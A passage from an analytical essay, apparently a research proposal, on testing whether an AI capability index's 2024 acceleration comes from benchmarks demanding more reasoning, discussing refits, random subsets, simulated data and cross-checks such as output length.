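| 0.8 | None | 2.0 times |

K and R would be harder to separate with real data, because models that reason well also tend to know more. Pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would help, because training for reasoning accounts for most of the difference between them. The early models are a bigger problem, since few of the older tests demand much reasoning. If the estimates of R before 2024 are very uncertain, the refit can't reliably show whether progress in reasoning sped up.

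A simpler approach is to choose older and newer benchmarks with the same average reasoning rating and refit the ordinary index on those. This discards data, which could hide a real acceleration.

The researchers could measure this risk by also discarding the same number of benchmarks at random, repeatedly. If the acceleration fell from 1.85 to 1.2 in the matched set but stayed above 1.5 in 95 of 100 random sets, the loss of data alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. If half the random sets also fell to 1.2, the matched result would mean very little. The researchers could also test the method on simulated models with known rates of progress in each skill, where it should find an acceleration only if they had put one in.

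### Cross-checks that do not depend on raters

Raters judge the solution they have in mind, which may not be the one people or models use, so the study also needs measurements of people and models at work. For example, Task 15 of bAbI, an old reading test, covers simple deduction, with questions such as what Emily is afraid of, given that she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. Any rater would call this reasoning, but when Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 of these questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the animal in the correct answer. Some of the differences between models apparently came from a tendency to name certain animals regardless of the premises.

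Output length, the amount of text a model writes before it answers, is a third possible cross-check, along with human time and the gain from a chain of thought. A model that writes out its reasoning should usually produce more text for an item that requires ten dependent steps than for one that requires two. Output length is easy to measure, and researchers can collect it for thousands of items with the same model and settings.

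Researchers would have to interpret answer length carefully. As with BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a long answer may be mostly routine work, while a model that finds the trick in a competition problem may need only three lines. A model that is stuck may also write far more than one that is reasoning well. Counting only correct answers would reduce that problem but leave out the hardest items. Developers also train some models to be brief, so a comparison across benchmarks should use the same few models.

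| Measure | Evidence of more reasoning | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | Skilled people take longer | Reading, typing or unfamiliar software |
| Chain-of-thought gain | Written steps help a model more | Better recall, or calculation that needs little planning |
| Output length | A model writes more before a correct answer | Repetitive work or a wordy model |

If raters judged that newer tests require more reasoning and all three measures showed the same trend, the result would be much more convincing than the ratings alone. But long routine calculations could also raise all three measures, so the researchers should check whether the trend remains among items that require little calculation.

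### What each outcome would show

If the ratings did not increase with release date, and the estimate were precise enough to rule out more than a small rise, Lewis's explanation would lose its main premise, at least for reasoning. The tests could still have shifted toward another skill that models were quickly getting better at, such as writing code.

If the ratings rose without tracking discrimination, newer tests would demand more reasoning, but the evidence Lewis found in Epoch's data would need another explanation, such as better items. The index could still be distorted, because a shift in skills can look like faster growth in capability without a matching change in discrimination.

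The refit matters most because it tests the acceleration itself. If the 2024 break remained at every reasonable weight, and the method had removed false breaks from simulated data, a shift toward reasoning in the benchmarks could not be the main cause. If the break disappeared at every weight but remained in the random subsets, the index's acceleration would probably come from the changing tests. A partial reduction is also plausible, since DeepSeek's models suggest that training for reasoning produced a real and sudden gain.

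Lewis doubts that even a complete disappearance would settle the argument. In the same comment, he pointed out that the capabilities people care about may depend more on reasoning at higher levels. The index could then have shifted toward reasoning along with the capabilities it is supposed to measure, and holding the weight fixed would introduce an error instead of removing one. School tests give this some support, because mathematics for a 14-year-old properly involves more problem solving than it does for an 8-year-old.

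But this defence of the index requires evidence about how much the weight on reasoning should rise. Test makers choose problems partly because models fail them or because a program can grade them, so a wave of new reasoning benchmarks in 2024 does not mean that valuable work came to depend more on reasoning. Raters could apply the same rubric to samples of paid work, from routine jobs to the most skilled. If the demand for reasoning rose about as steeply from routine to skilled jobs as it does from easier to harder benchmarks, a changing weight would be easier to justify. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad guide to AI progress because they are closer to what people care about.
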